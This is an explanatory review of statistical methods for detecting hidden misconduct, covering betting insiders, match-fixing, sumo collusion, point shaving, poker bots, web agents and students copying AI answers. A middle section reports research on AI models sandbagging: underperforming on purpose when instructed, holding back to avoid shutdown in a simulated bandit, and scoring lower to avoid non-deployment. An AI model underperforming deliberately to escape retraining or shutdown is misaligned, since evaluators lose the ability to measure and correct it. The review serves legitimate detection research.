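Gomez-Cram and colleagues had studied three accounts that bet on Maduro's removal, and one of them looks very much like the account in the indictment. It opened on December 27, traded $33,933.26 and made $409,882.03. Nechepurenko does not say it is Van Dyke's, because the team did not identify the owner, but both figures match those in the indictment to within about a dollar, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

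The repeated-skill test could not catch this account, and it classified all three as lucky winners. The one-event rule fits the account well, but the team used the Maduro accounts to motivate the rule before applying it to everybody else, so this is not an independent test. One of the other two accounts later placed a $4,000 trade in an unrelated market, which should have disqualified it under a strict application of the rule.

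That exception also shows how easy the rule is to avoid. An insider could open the account two weeks early, or place a few bets on football afterwards. Mitts thinks Van Dyke was unusually easy to trace because he used a personal email address, and that most informed trading is very difficult or impossible to detect. If so, the cases that reach court will mostly involve careless insiders, a bias that also affects SEC cases.

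An acquittal of Van Dyke would not necessarily mean that the one-event rule had flagged a bettor with no inside information. His lawyers argued that the contracts were not swaps, a type of financial contract covered by federal commodities law. The judge refused to dismiss the case, but Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, reports that the question remains open for the trial. The defence also plans to argue that people did not widely regard such bets by soldiers as illegal or improper. The jury could accept either argument and still believe that he knew about the raid.

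## How is losing on purpose told from losing honestly?

Gamblers who bribe a footballer to lose are informed bettors, because they have arranged the result they bet on. Investigators can look for them in betting records, as they look for insiders on Polymarket. They can also examine the player's record, but a poor performance usually has an honest explanation, such as injury, fatigue or a better opponent. Losing also takes less skill than winning, and players who lose on purpose can choose how bad they look.

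### Betting on fixed matches

Monitors of betting markets compare a bookmaker's odds with a forecast from public information, such as the strength of the teams, the score and the time left. Suppose the forecast gives the visiting team a 25% chance of winning a football match that is 0–0 at half-time. Ignoring the bookmaker's margin, the matching odds are 4.0, so a winning $1 bet pays back $4. If the odds fall to 2.5 within five minutes, the implied probability has risen to 40%, although nothing has happened on the pitch. Somebody may know that the home team will lose, or people in the stadium may have noticed that its goalkeeper is limping.

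Sportradar, a company that monitors betting for sports leagues, tracks the odds of more than 600 bookmakers and receives data on individual accounts, according to its *Anti-Match-Fixing Detection*. The account data can reveal suspicious betting that the odds do not. Sportradar's report on 2025, *Integrity in Action*, describes suspicious bets on corner kicks in a match whose main odds stayed stable. Accounts that rarely bet on corners had suddenly staked similar amounts on them within short periods.

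In a busy market, even large bets on the result may hardly move the odds. *Integrity at Stake* (Winkelmann, Vienken and colleagues, 2026) therefore models the amounts bet during matches. The data come from a large European bookmaker and cover 1,097 matches in Serie B, the second tier of Italian football, from 2018 to 2021. Adding up the stakes on each team in each minute gave 235,882 observations.

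They used a state-space model, which assumes that a hidden quantity drives the observed data. Here the hidden quantity is the general level of betting activity in a match. One part of the model gives the probability that nobody bets on a team in a given minute. When somebody does, the model assumes that

log(stake) = expected level + hidden activity + noise

hidden activity = 0.985 × activity one minute earlier + effects of goals and half-time + random change

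The expected level depends on the team's usual stakes, its pre-match chance of winning, the score, red cards and the minute. For example, a red card for the opponent more than triples the expected stake on a team. The factor 0.985 makes unusual activity fade slowly, with about 40% remaining after an hour, so a busy match does not trigger a new alarm every minute.

For each minute, the model uses the earlier minutes to predict a range of possible stakes. Winkelmann and colleagues flagged any stake above the 99.8th percentile of this range, which gave 195 flags in 174 matches. The average flagged stake was about 19 times the overall average.

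The people behind these stakes showed little sign of knowing the results. The teams they backed won 17.1% of the time, although the odds implied an average chance of 23.6%. Someone who bet the same amount on every flagged team would have lost 40% of the money, while the bookmaker's margin costs the average bettor about 8.7%. The backed teams were also slightly less likely than usual to score in the next three minutes.

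The number of flags is not suspicious either. If the model described honest betting perfectly, 0.2% of stakes, or around 400 in this data, would exceed the threshold by chance. About half that many did. Among the 20 most extreme stakes, 13 were close to 51, 77 or 103 in the bookmaker's scaled units, which are roughly in the ratio 2 to 3 to 4. These stakes look like round sums bet by single customers, perhaps the most the bookmaker would accept.

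Nobody has documented a fixed match in these three seasons, so the study cannot measure how often the method would detect one. Winkelmann and colleagues chose Serie B because of its earlier scandals, and they mention that a related method, using odds and stakes from before kick-off, identified suspicious matches in seasons with known fixes. Their own method examines one minute at a time, so fixers could avoid detection by spreading their bets over the whole match.

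### Why counts of suspicious matches do not measure fixing

Sportradar counted 1,116 suspicious matches in 2025, down 1% from 2024. It reports a rate of one in 709 matches, which implies that it monitored about 790,000, although its website advertises coverage of more than a million. The International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA), which represents bookmakers, reported 300 alerts, up 29%. It monitors over 1.5 million matches, according to its *Football and tennis continue to dominate suspicious betting activity* (2026), so it raised an alert for about one in 5,000. Sportradar's rate is about seven times as high, but the two organisations cover different matches and have different rules for what to report.

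The number of suspicious matches depends on three unknown quantities:

suspicious matches = fixed matches × power + honest matches × false-positive rate

If a monitor wrongly flagged one honest match in 1,000, it would flag about 790 of 790,000 matches even if none were fixed. If it caught only a tenth of fixed matches, there could be far more of them than the number flagged. To estimate either rate, a monitor would need a set of matches already sorted into fixed and honest without using betting data.

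Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Sportradar's rate of suspicious matches fell from one in 608 to one in 709, but mainly because it monitored about 15% more matches and found nearly the same number of suspicious ones. Suspicious cricket matches rose from 16 to 59, which the company attributes partly to better detection. IBIA links its increase to wider coverage and better analysis.

Some fixes may leave no trace in the betting. In 2015, Italian investigators found that the management of the club Catania had fixed five matches to avoid relegation, a motive that does not require a bet. Some of the more than 99.5% of events that Sportradar called "free from suspicion" may therefore still have been fixed.

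Sports tribunals accept betting reports as evidence. Sportradar calls its system "CAS-endorsed", after the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears appeals against sporting bans. In 2016 the court upheld the exclusion of the Albanian club Skënderbeu from the Champions League, in a case that relied heavily on Sportradar's reports. The judges treated the reports as valuable evidence but also looked for other facts that supported the same conclusion. Similarly, the chess federation accepts a lower z-score when there is evidence from the playing hall.

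Sportradar says that human analysts review every alert and that it supported 125 sanctions in 2025. IBIA says its members' information helped prove that 54 matches were corrupt. These outcomes only partly confirm that the alerts are accurate, because the alerts were often part of the evidence in the same cases.

### Sumo wrestlers who need one more win

Incentives can show where to look for deliberate losses when there is no betting data. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) studied professional sumo in Japan, where each wrestler in the top ranks fights 15 bouts per tournament. A wrestler rises in the rankings with at least eight wins and falls otherwise. The eighth win is worth about 11 places, and any other win is worth about three.

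One rough estimate values each place in the rankings at $3,000 a year. A wrestler with seven wins and seven losses gains about $33,000 a year by winning the last bout, while an opponent who already has eight wins gives up only about $9,000 a year by losing it. Both can profit if the opponent loses on purpose and receives something in return.

The data covers over 32,000 bouts between January 1989 and January 2000. Of the wrestlers, 26.0% finished with eight wins and only 12.2% with seven, whereas 19.6% would finish with each total if every bout were a coin flip. On day 15, the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win won about 25 percentage points more often than expected, even after Duggan and Levitt accounted for how the same two wrestlers did against each other at other times. The excess was about 15 points on day 14 and 11 on day 13, and there was none on day 11.

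If deliberate losses explain all of the excess wins, opponents threw about half of these last-day bouts. The wrestler wins all of those and half of the honest ones, for a win rate of 75%. Even then, a third of his wins are honest, so the statistics cannot show that any particular bout was fixed.

Luck cannot explain such a large excess over so many bouts, but effort might, because a wrestler with more to gain should try harder. Duggan and Levitt therefore looked at what happened the next time the same two wrestlers met. If the loser threw the first bout as a favour, the winner might return it by losing the next. If the winner only tried harder, he has no reason to do worse than usual in the next bout.

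The table follows the wrestler who needed the win on one of the last three days of a tournament. It shows how far his win rate was above or below 50%, in percentage points.

| Meeting between the two wrestlers | All cases | He won the crucial bout | He lost the crucial bout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two meetings before | −0.2 | +2.0 | −4.1 |
| Crucial bout | +15.1 | | |
| Next meeting | −7.3 | −8.2 | −5.6 |
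| The meeting after that | −0.2 | +3.1 | −6.1 |

Wrestlers who won the crucial bout did about 10 points worse the next time the pair met than they had before that bout, and then recovered. Those who lost it showed no dip. This pattern fits winners repaying a favour and is hard to explain by effort. There was also no dip after bouts that both wrestlers needed to win, when neither had a reason to lose on purpose.

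Duggan and Levitt estimate that the winners gave back about two-thirds of their extra wins. They suspect that cash covered the rest, but they have no evidence of payments. They also considered whether wrestlers lose out of kindness to opponents who need the win more, but thought it unlikely because wrestlers give up so much by losing. Losing out of kindness would still be losing on purpose, though it would not explain why the favour is returned.

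Other patterns also fit collusion, though some are weaker evidence than the rematches. The excess disappeared in three tournaments held while the media were covering allegations of match-rigging. Wrestlers should have tried just as hard in those tournaments, but three tournaments give too imprecise an estimate to rule out that effort adds several points. The excess also disappeared when the opponent was competing for a prize. The opponent may have refused to sell the bout, but an opponent with a prize at stake should also try harder. Two other predictions got no clear support: wrestlers who met more often did not seem to collude more, and those in the last year of their careers did not clearly collude less.

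At the time, the sumo association dismissed all allegations of rigging as inventions by disgraced former wrestlers. In 2011 Japanese police found text messages in which wrestlers arranged the results of bouts, and the association cancelled a tournament. The messages were about later bouts than the study covered, but they confirmed that wrestlers traded wins.

### Favourites who win by too little

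In American college basketball, people often bet on the margin of victory. If the bookmaker's point spread is 14, a bet on the favourite pays only if the favourite wins by more than 14, which is called covering the spread. Players on a strong team can therefore take a bribe to win by a smaller margin, which is called point shaving. In Sports Illustrated's *Shaving Lather* (2006), Stevin Smith, who shaved points for Arizona State in 1994, explained that he let up on defence because everyone looks for wild passes and terrible shots.

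Wolfers (2006), in *Point Shaving*, looked for evidence of the practice in the results of 44,120 games between 1989 and 2005. He argued that bribery should mostly affect strong favourites, because only they can easily win and still miss the spread. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn prof point shaving possibly a factor in tourney* (2006) reports that small favourites covered the spread about 50% of the time, but large favourites only 47%. Teams favoured by 14 points often won by 12 or 13, and much less often by 15 or 16.

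Wolfers estimated that about 6% of strong favourites shaved points, where a strong favourite is a team expected to win by at least 12, as *Widespread corruption in sports gambling* recounts. The arithmetic is simple if honest favourites cover half the time and those who shave points never do:

0.94 × 50% + 0.06 × 0% = 47%

This comes to at least 1% of all games, or roughly 500 over the 16 years. If those 500 are 6% of the games with a strong favourite, there were about 8,000 such games, and a shortfall of three percentage points is more than five standard deviations, which luck is unlikely to explain. But the estimate depends entirely on assuming that honest strong favourites would cover the spread half the time. In a radio interview, KSUT's *Economist claims to have evidence of point shaving* (2006), Wolfers said his method could not identify the games or teams involved.

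There are honest reasons for a strong favourite to miss the spread. Suppose the spread is 14 and a team leads by 15 with five minutes left. It is almost certain to win, so it holds on to the ball to use up time and wins by 13. A team that leads by only five has to keep scoring. Honest play can therefore turn margins slightly above the spread into margins slightly below it much more often than the reverse. University of Illinois' *No foul* (2006) describes this explanation by the economists Dan Bernhardt and Steven Heston, who also pointed to the depth of teams' benches when players get into foul trouble.

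The 47% could also have a simpler cause. Famous teams attract bets because they are popular, and a bookmaker can take advantage of this by setting the spread a little too high. Favourites would then cover less often, but this alone would not explain why so many win by just under the spread.

Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, tested the honest explanation on games where point shaving was implausible. Some of these games had no betting line, so there was little reason to bribe anyone. They also used changes in the spread before the game, because the spread should shrink if fixers bet heavily on the underdog. The same pattern appeared in the games where corruption was unlikely. This is strong evidence against Wolfers's estimate, because whatever causes the pattern in those games probably causes it in the others too.

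A better null model leads to the same conclusion. In *Do basketball scoring patterns reflect illegal point shaving or optimal in-game adjustments*, Gregory (2018) modeled teams that care only about winning and adjust their play to the score and the time left. He estimated the model from the first halves of real games and then simulated the final margins. The simulations produced the pattern that Wolfers had attributed to corruption, although the model included no corruption.

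Diemer and Leeds (2010), in *Point Shaving in NCAA Basketball*, still found support for the original claim. The evidence of point shaving was stronger when the incentive to do it was greater, and it was not significant in post-season games, when players care more about the result. Teams that only want to win should manage a lead in much the same way in both the regular season and the post-season, so this difference counts against the honest explanation. But there are far fewer post-season games, which makes any pattern harder to detect.

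In *The Point Spread as a Reference Point*, Leeds later found that favourites also often miss the spread in the professional NBA, where high salaries make bribery unlikely. In *Market evidence against widespread point shaving in college basketball*, Berkowitz, Depken and Gandar (2018) compared the results with bettors' expectations, which they calculated from bets on who would win and the odds at half-time. They too concluded that widespread shaving was unlikely. Most later research has rejected Wolfers's conclusion, according to the review *A case study in sports law analytics*.

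Some players do shave points, as Smith did, and a federal gambling investigation reportedly examined college basketball in 2025, according to the University of Maryland (2025). Wolfers's statistic cannot measure how many players do it, because honest play would produce the same margins. The sumo study is more convincing because it tested for a pattern that match-fixing would produce and honest wrestling would not.

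### Scores worse than guessing

A score can be so low that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Suppose someone answers 100 questions with two options each and gets only 36 right. Someone guessing at random would score 36 or lower with a probability of about 0.003. The respondent probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

Psychologists developed this test to examine people who may be faking a memory problem, for instance to get compensation after an accident. The patient sees a series of pictures and then has to pick each one out of a pair. Someone with no memory of the pictures would be right about half the time. The test compares the patient's score with pure guessing, so it needs no data on how honest patients behave.

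A low score still does not prove bad intentions. A patient who misunderstood the instructions and picked the picture they had not seen would also score far below 50.

The test also misses most fakers. Someone who remembers every picture but gives the wrong answer half the time scores 50, like a person who remembers nothing. Suppose the psychologist flags anyone with 41 or fewer right, which happens to about 4% of guessers. A faker who gets 45% right on average will be flagged about a quarter of the time. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, notes that such low scores are rare even among people who fake, so clinicians combine several tests. They also use cut-off scores above the level of guessing, which requires data on people with genuine impairments.

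### AI models told to do badly

An AI model can score misleadingly high on a test if it has already seen the answers, and misleadingly low if it underperforms on purpose. Deliberate underperformance worries people who test for dangerous abilities, because a model might hide them to avoid being retrained or restricted.

Cacioli tried the clinical test on three small language models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so guessing would get 10% right. In one condition, Cacioli instructed the models to underperform deliberately and act like a much weaker model. Cacioli specified in advance that the method would look promising if scores were significantly below 10% in at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject.

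None did. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama in law. The results for economics show how differently the models responded:

| Model | Normal instructions | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Phi | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |

Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction to underperform. But when Cacioli told them to pick the answer they thought least likely to be correct, they scored far below chance, so they could clearly recognise and avoid right answers. The test would have caught them if they had done this when told to underperform.

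Llama underperformed by favouring certain positions in the list of options. It chose the fifth or sixth option, E or F, 58% of the time. In physics, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on questions where E was correct. A model that mostly picks E regardless of the question will get about 10% right if the correct answers are spread evenly, so its score will fall towards chance but not below it.

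The wrong answers at E and F may just have happened to be tempting. Cacioli (2026) moved the options to new positions in a second experiment, reported in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*. Llama chose E for 51% of questions in the original order and 50% in the new one, so its preference was mostly for the position. In the new order, it got 72% right when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A.

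The 4% is well below chance only because Llama rarely chose A, which a careless investigator could miss. On a test with too many correct answers at A, a model with this habit could score below 10% without knowing any of the answers. Investigators who look for scores below chance should therefore randomise the order of the options.

An unusual preference for some positions could be a warning sign, but the evidence is limited to one small model. Llama gave the same letter before and after the change on only 37% of questions, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as proof that it was following position. The size of the preference also varied, as Llama had chosen E only 32% of the time in the first experiment, which used the same questions and the same instruction to underperform. Nobody knows how often other unusual instructions would produce a similar preference in a model that is doing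 its best. A more capable model could also choose plausible wrong answers in varied positions.

### A model that stops just below the limit

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) presents a likelihood-ratio test for detecting a model that strategically hides its abilities. A bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choices between options with uncertain rewards. In the paper's version, an AI agent faces 50 tasks and chooses one of five actions in each. Each response gets a danger score from 0 to 90, and the agent aims for high scores. The evaluators shut the agent down if its total reaches a limit. Otherwise, it can act freely for some time afterwards.

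The agent's best strategy is often to hold back. Under a lenient limit, it chooses the most dangerous action for the first five to ten tasks and then switches to safer ones. Under a strict limit, it has to switch sooner and mostly choose the safest action.

The test compares this strategy with an incapable agent that always chooses the safest action:

likelihood ratio = P(scores if incapable) / P(scores if holding back)

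A high ratio suggests that the agent really is incapable. The most dangerous action produces an "extremely dangerous" response 75% of the time, and the safest does so 1% of the time. One such response in the first task is 75 times as likely from an agent that begins with the most dangerous action as from an incapable one, and three in a row are over 400,000 times as likely.

Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 records of each kind of agent. With a limit of 500 points, the test distinguished the agents almost perfectly, because the strategic agent revealed its abilities before it began holding back. With a limit of 100, which allows only one extremely dangerous response, the test was almost useless if the agent expected 100 free steps afterwards. So the test works best when the evaluators are lenient, or when the agent wrongly believes they are. A limit of 100 is also very strict, since even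 the incapable agent would average 120 points over 50 tasks if nobody stopped it.

These results all come from simulations in which the investigator knows exactly how both kinds of agent behave. The comparison is also easy because the incapable agent is as harmless as the model allows, whereas an honest agent with moderate abilities would produce some dangerous responses. Dyer and colleagues add that an advanced agent might expect the test and hold back in a less predictable way.

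Cacioli describes a contest in which one group of researchers trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Detection methods based on accuracy failed because the models copied the performance of weaker ones. Investigators with access to a model's internal parameters can also make small random changes to them. Dyer and colleagues cite research in which this sometimes improved the scores of deliberately underperforming models, presumably because it disrupted the underperformance more than the underlying ability.

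In most of this research, investigators tell or train a model to do badly. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object that a model that gives wrong answers when told to may just be following instructions. Such an experiment shows that the model can underperform, but is weak evidence of whether it would do so unprompted. Instructed models are still useful for testing detection methods, because the investigator knows which answers to trust, much as confessed cheats are useful for testing methods of detecting cheating in chess. But the results may not carry over to models that underperform without being told or trained to, and they don't show how often models underperform on purpose.

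Summerfield and colleagues also discuss a less direct experiment that, like the sumo study, changes what a good result is worth. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. It did worse than without this warning, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. Nobody had told the model to give wrong answers, so this is better evidence that a model may underperform to reach a goal. But the researchers supplied both the goal and the reason to do badly, so the experiment cannot show how often a model would find such a reason by itself.

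## How is software told from a human by what it does?

Unlike people who test an AI model, poker sites, website owners and teachers often have to work out whether a person or a program made the decisions they see. Results seldom help, because bots win and lose much as people do. *Poker Bots Invade Online Gambling* (Dance, 2011) quotes a consultant to two large poker sites who said that more than 90% of bots lost money, while *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots* (Bloomberg News, 2024) describes bots that win.

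*Identifying MMORPG Bots*, a study of online role-playing games, points out that many bots do only what an ordinary player could do. Investigators therefore have to look at how an agent acts.

| Evidence | Why software differs | Honest people who look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Input (mouse and keys) | A program can click a button without moving a mouse to it | Users of touchscreens, keyboard shortcuts or aids for disabled people |
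| Rhythm (reaction times, session lengths) | A program does not get tired, and may take as long over easy decisions as over hard ones | People who play many games at once, or who share an account |
| Decisions | A program can apply the same rule every time | Players who learned from the same book or coach |

### Timing and bet sizes in poker

To compare reaction times, an investigator needs the whole distribution and not just the average. Here is an invented example:

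| Time taken to act | Ordinary players | Suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 second | 30% | 2% |
| Up to 2 seconds | 55% | 50% |
| Up to 3 seconds | 68% | 97% |
| Up to 10 seconds | 95% | 100% |

Both make about half their decisions within two seconds, so their medians are nearly the same. But the suspect almost never acts at once or pauses for long. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard method, measures the difference by the largest gap between the two columns, which is 29 percentage points at three seconds.

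With 10,000 decisions, luck would move the suspect's percentages by only about half a point. Habit is a more plausible innocent explanation, because nobody plays exactly like the average player. The investigator should therefore find out how many honest players are this far from the average. If one in 200 is, a site that flagged everyone this far out would flag 500 of its 100,000 honest accounts.

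The fairest comparison for a suspected bot is with people who play many tables at once, because they act quickly, rarely think for long and play long hours, and so resemble bots more than casual players do. *A Behavior Analysis-Based Game Bot Detection Approach Considering Various Play Styles* (2015) criticises earlier research on game bots for using one model for all players, even though honest people play in different ways.

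Fatigue and emotion can show that a person is playing. TechRadar's *How to profit from online poker bots* mentions "tilt", the reckless play that often follows the loss of a big pot. Suppose an account normally plays 22% of its hands, but plays 28% of the 1,000 hands that follow big losses. The z-score of that increase is about 4.6, so a person is probably playing, unless somebody programmed a bot to imitate tilt. The absence of tilt is much weaker evidence of a bot, since disciplined people avoid it too.

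Human players' bet sizes are often regular because poker sites provide buttons for common sizes such as half the pot. Bet sizes are therefore more useful for checking whether two accounts run the same program than for telling whether one account is software. Suppose that one player in five usually bets half the pot, and that two copies of a program would always share a usual size. If both accounts usually bet half the pot, that match is five times as likely for two copies as for two unrelated players. If both usually bet 57% of the pot, and only one player in 500 does so, the match is 500 times as likely.

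### Ten accounts that played alike

In July 2010 a poster on the Two Plus Two forum noticed that three PokerStars accounts played in very similar ways. Marcus (2010), in *Poker Bot Cheating Ring Uncovered at PokerStars!*, recounts how PokerTableRatings, a site that collected statistics on online players, then found ten such accounts. It listed 28 statistics for each, including how often the account chose to put money into the pot. It also combined six statistics into a single distance between accounts:

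distance = √(sum of the squared differences)

For example, if one account plays 20% of its hands and raises with 15%, and another plays 21% and raises with 17%, the distance between them is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2.

PokerTableRatings took one suspected bot and measured its distance from every player with at least 100,000 hands that year at the same stakes. The other suspected bots were all within 2.39, while everyone else was at least 32.94 away.

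The long records matter because luck affects these statistics too. After 500 hands, two copies of a program that plays 20% of its hands would typically differ by about 2.5 percentage points in the share of hands they played, compared with about 0.2 points after 100,000 hands.

The distances show that the ten accounts were alike and that their style was unusual. But PokerTableRatings measured everyone's distance from a suspected bot, not from each other, so we can't tell how often two ordinary players are equally alike. It also chose the six statistics, and if it picked those on which the suspects agreed best, the gap is exaggerated, though probably not by enough to explain a factor of 14.

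Similar statistics could also mean that one person was playing all ten accounts by hand. If each account had played at least 100,000 hands by mid-July, they averaged over 5,000 hands a day between them. At 75 hands an hour per table, a person playing eight tables at once would need about eight and a half hours a day without a day off, which some professionals might manage.

The accounts also always gave up when certain bluffs failed to make the opponent fold and the opponent bet again. A person who gave up 90% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of doing so 50 times in a row. But giving up a failed bluff is usually sensible, and someone who did it 99% of the time would have a 61% chance. A fixed response is therefore good evidence of software only where good players vary theirs.

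PokerStars reached the same conclusion in its own investigation and closed the accounts. According to Dance, it returned more than $57,000 to players and later hired Bryan Taylor, a professional who had alerted the company after three of his regular opponents played suspiciously alike.

### How many bots do poker sites catch?

Poker sites say how many bot accounts they have closed, but nobody knows how many they miss. Payment Expert's *Firm but fair partypoker terminates 277 bot accounts* (2019) reports that partypoker returned $735,000 to players, about $2,650 per closed account. Former professional players had trained partypoker's fraud team to recognise suspicious play.

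PokerStars told Pennsylvania regulators that its own systems detect 88.96% of "all bots", according to Card Player. This is presumably the share of known bots that its systems caught before a player reported them, since PokerStars cannot count bots that nobody has found. If there was one undiscovered bot for every two known ones, the systems caught about 59% of the total.

Reports from players remain important, according to 888poker's head of poker in iGaming Suppliers' *888poker recovers over $350,000 for players who lost to AI bots*. Poker Academy's *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy* describes a player who identified more than 130 suspected bots on the site WPT Global over four months. The site banned many of them and paid him about $3.85 per bot.

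A bot that is still playing may already have been detected. PokerStars said it had left the ten accounts open while it searched for related ones, because banning some would have alerted the owner. In January 2026 another operator banned 98 accounts within hours of a social media post about a bot farm, according to European Business Magazine. The operator may have acted so quickly because it already suspected them.

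*Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues, 2018) describes one attempt to automate the work, "Project BOT", which ended early. Two or three consultants and one or two of a gambling company's own experts developed a system to detect poker bots. They used all three kinds of evidence: what players did in each situation, the timing of their actions, and their clicks. They also had technical details such as internet addresses.

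The developers considered the results promising, but the company cancelled the project because nobody could predict how well the finished system would work. The developers could not promise a delivery date either, and the business owners lost patience. Arpteg and colleagues give no detection or false-positive rates.

### AI agents on websites

AI agents that use a web browser can read a page, decide what to do and click, so website owners want to tell them apart from people and simpler bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (July 2026), Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues tried to find out how little data this requires.

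Researchers recorded 1,025 sessions in which the AI model Claude carried out ten kinds of task, such as filling in forms and reading Wikipedia. Claude controlled the browser through Playwright, a widely used automation tool. The human data came from a public collection of over 14,000 sessions in which people solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. The researchers also simulated 5,000 sessions by simpler bots.

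Choudhary and colleagues first trained four classifiers to separate humans from bots, then tested them on agents. Three of the four misclassified between 30% and 39% of the agents as human. When the researchers trained classifiers with agents as a third category, none missed an agent. They conclude that detectors need this third category. But the first classifiers were trained without any examples of agents, and the researchers acknowledge that a two-way classifier would catch agents if it were trained on agents labelled as bots. The improvement may therefore come mostly from adding agents to the training data, rather than from the third category.

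To find the smallest useful set of measurements, researchers trained 9,401 classifiers, each on a different combination of up to five of 17 measurements. Two were enough to catch every agent: how often a mouse movement was recorded and how much the length of a click varied. It took five to also separate humans from simple bots. Every classifier also received seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether the session included any typing, so "two" slightly understates the information used.

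A classifier that used only one measurement also caught every agent, because it had learned to label everyone an agent. Two-thirds of its flags were therefore wrong.

The most important finding is that the agents could be distinguished from people by how Playwright sends input. The researchers had expected to recognize agents by a pause while the model decides, followed by a burst of actions, but they could remove all four measurements of this rhythm without missing any agents. A person moves the mouse in many small steps on the way to a button, and holds the mouse button down for a slightly different time on each click. Playwright issues a click as a command, with few or no movements before it and hardly any variation in length.

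The classifier therefore detects an automation tool, and it might give the same result for an ordinary script that uses Playwright without any AI. The study's data cannot rule this out, because its simple bots were simulated and did not use Playwright.

The classifiers still caught every agent when the researchers made the cursor follow paths recorded from real people. But input signals weaken as software imitates human input more completely. Choudhary and colleagues expect that agents that do not send their input through such tools would probably evade this detector.

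Another weakness is that the people and the agents did different tasks. People solving a CAPTCHA move the mouse almost constantly, while someone reading an article may hardly touch it and so could resemble an agent. The researchers removed the measurements most closely linked to the task, such as typing speed, and still caught every agent, but they kept the rate of mouse movements, which also depends on the task. Recordings of people doing the same ten tasks as the agents would show whether the differences came from the task.

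The tests also included too few people to show that false positives are rare enough for a busy website. The ten test sets contained about 1,540 human sessions, and the main classifiers classified none of them as agents. Even if each session came from a different person, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.2%. If one visitor in 1,000 is an agent, a detector with that rate would flag two humans for every agent.

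### Which agent is it?

In *Whose Agent Are You?* (June 2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues tried to identify which agent product was using a website. They built a site with seven pages of small tasks and sent six agents through it 30 times each: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern. For comparison, they recruited 30 people and ran three traditional crawlers, which are programs that download pages by following links.

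| Evidence | Visitors identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 86% |
| How the visitor sets up an encrypted connection | 77% |
| Technical labels on each request | 82% |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% |

The last row leaves out the crawlers, which do not interact with the page. Humans were the hardest group to recognise by timing alone, presumably because people browse at such different speeds.

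ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had nearly identical connections and labels, and a classifier using only the connections or only the labels never identified Gemini correctly. On the page they differed slightly in how they moved the mouse and typed. Skyvern was easier to recognise because it filled in text boxes without pressing any keys.

The perfect score is partly due to the experiment's design. Four of the agents skipped the last task in all 30 runs, whereas the researchers told the human participants to complete every page. The classifier's data included which pages each visitor had opened, so it could use this difference, which would not exist on a site where visitors go wherever they like. The people also all used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so the connection data may have identified the laptop and not the human. When Kang and colleagues removed the details most likely to reveal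 the machine, connection data became less reliable for recognising humans, but behaviour on the page still identified everyone.

The classifier was tested on only 30 people, so even with a perfect score, its error rate for humans could be nearly 10%. The researchers also did not test it on later versions of the agents, and an update could change the habits the classifier relies on.

### Students who copy an assistant's answers

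A student who copies answers from an AI assistant by hand still types and clicks like a human, so the teacher has only the answers to judge, just as a chess investigator may have only the moves. Correct answers are poor evidence, because good students give them too. Braun and colleagues therefore test for planted wrong answers, which they steered assistants towards by altering pictures. They count the matches with those answers and give each question its own weight.

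Let p be the probability that the assistant gives the planted answer to a question, and q the probability that an honest student does. The likelihood ratio for that question is

p / q if the student gives the planted answer

(1 − p) / (1 − q) if the student gives any other answer

and the teacher multiplies the ratios for all the questions.

Suppose the assistant gives the planted answer to each of two questions 90% of the time. Only 5% of honest students choose the planted answer on the first question, but 45% choose it on the second, where it reflects a common misunderstanding. The assistant is then 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely as an honest student to give the planted answer on the first question, but only 0.90 / 0.45 = 2 times as likely on the second.

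| Student gives the planted answer to | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|
| Both questions | 18 × 2 = 36 |
| The first only | 18 × 0.18 ≈ 3.3 |
| The second only | 0.11 × 2 ≈ 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.11 × 0.18 ≈ 0.02 |

A single match can therefore count for or against copying, depending on the question. A match on the first question alone is evidence of copying, but a match on the second alone is about five times as likely from an honest student as from a copier. A match is the strongest evidence of copying when the assistant nearly always gives that answer and students hardly ever do. If both rarely give it, a match isn't evidence either way.

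Multiplying the ratios assumes that an honest student's answers to different questions are independent. Suppose two planted answers each attract 5% of honest students, and the assistant again gives each one 90% of the time, and so both 81% of the time. The ratio for two matches is 18 × 18 = 324 if the questions are unrelated, but only 0.81 / 0.05 ≈ 16 if the same misunderstanding always leads honest students to both answers. Braun and colleagues argue that weak or tired students make more mistakes in general, but have no reason to keep choosing the wrong answers that the researchers picked at random. This is reasonable for tiredness, but less so when the questions cover the same topic.

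Planting answers worked best in one of the three question collections, but even there the assistants gave the planted answer to only about 8% of the questions they had previously got right. The researchers kept the questions on which planting worked and asked each assistant every one of them 30 times to estimate p.

The resulting assignment works best for the assistants it was designed around. It also worked fairly well for Gemini 3 Flash, but less well for GPT-5.4. To catch 95% of students who copied from GPT-5.4, a teacher would have to flag about 26% of honest students. The test is meant to catch students who copy most of their answers without checking them, so someone who asks for help with two questions out of 20 will usually go unnoticed.

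### Automation and permission

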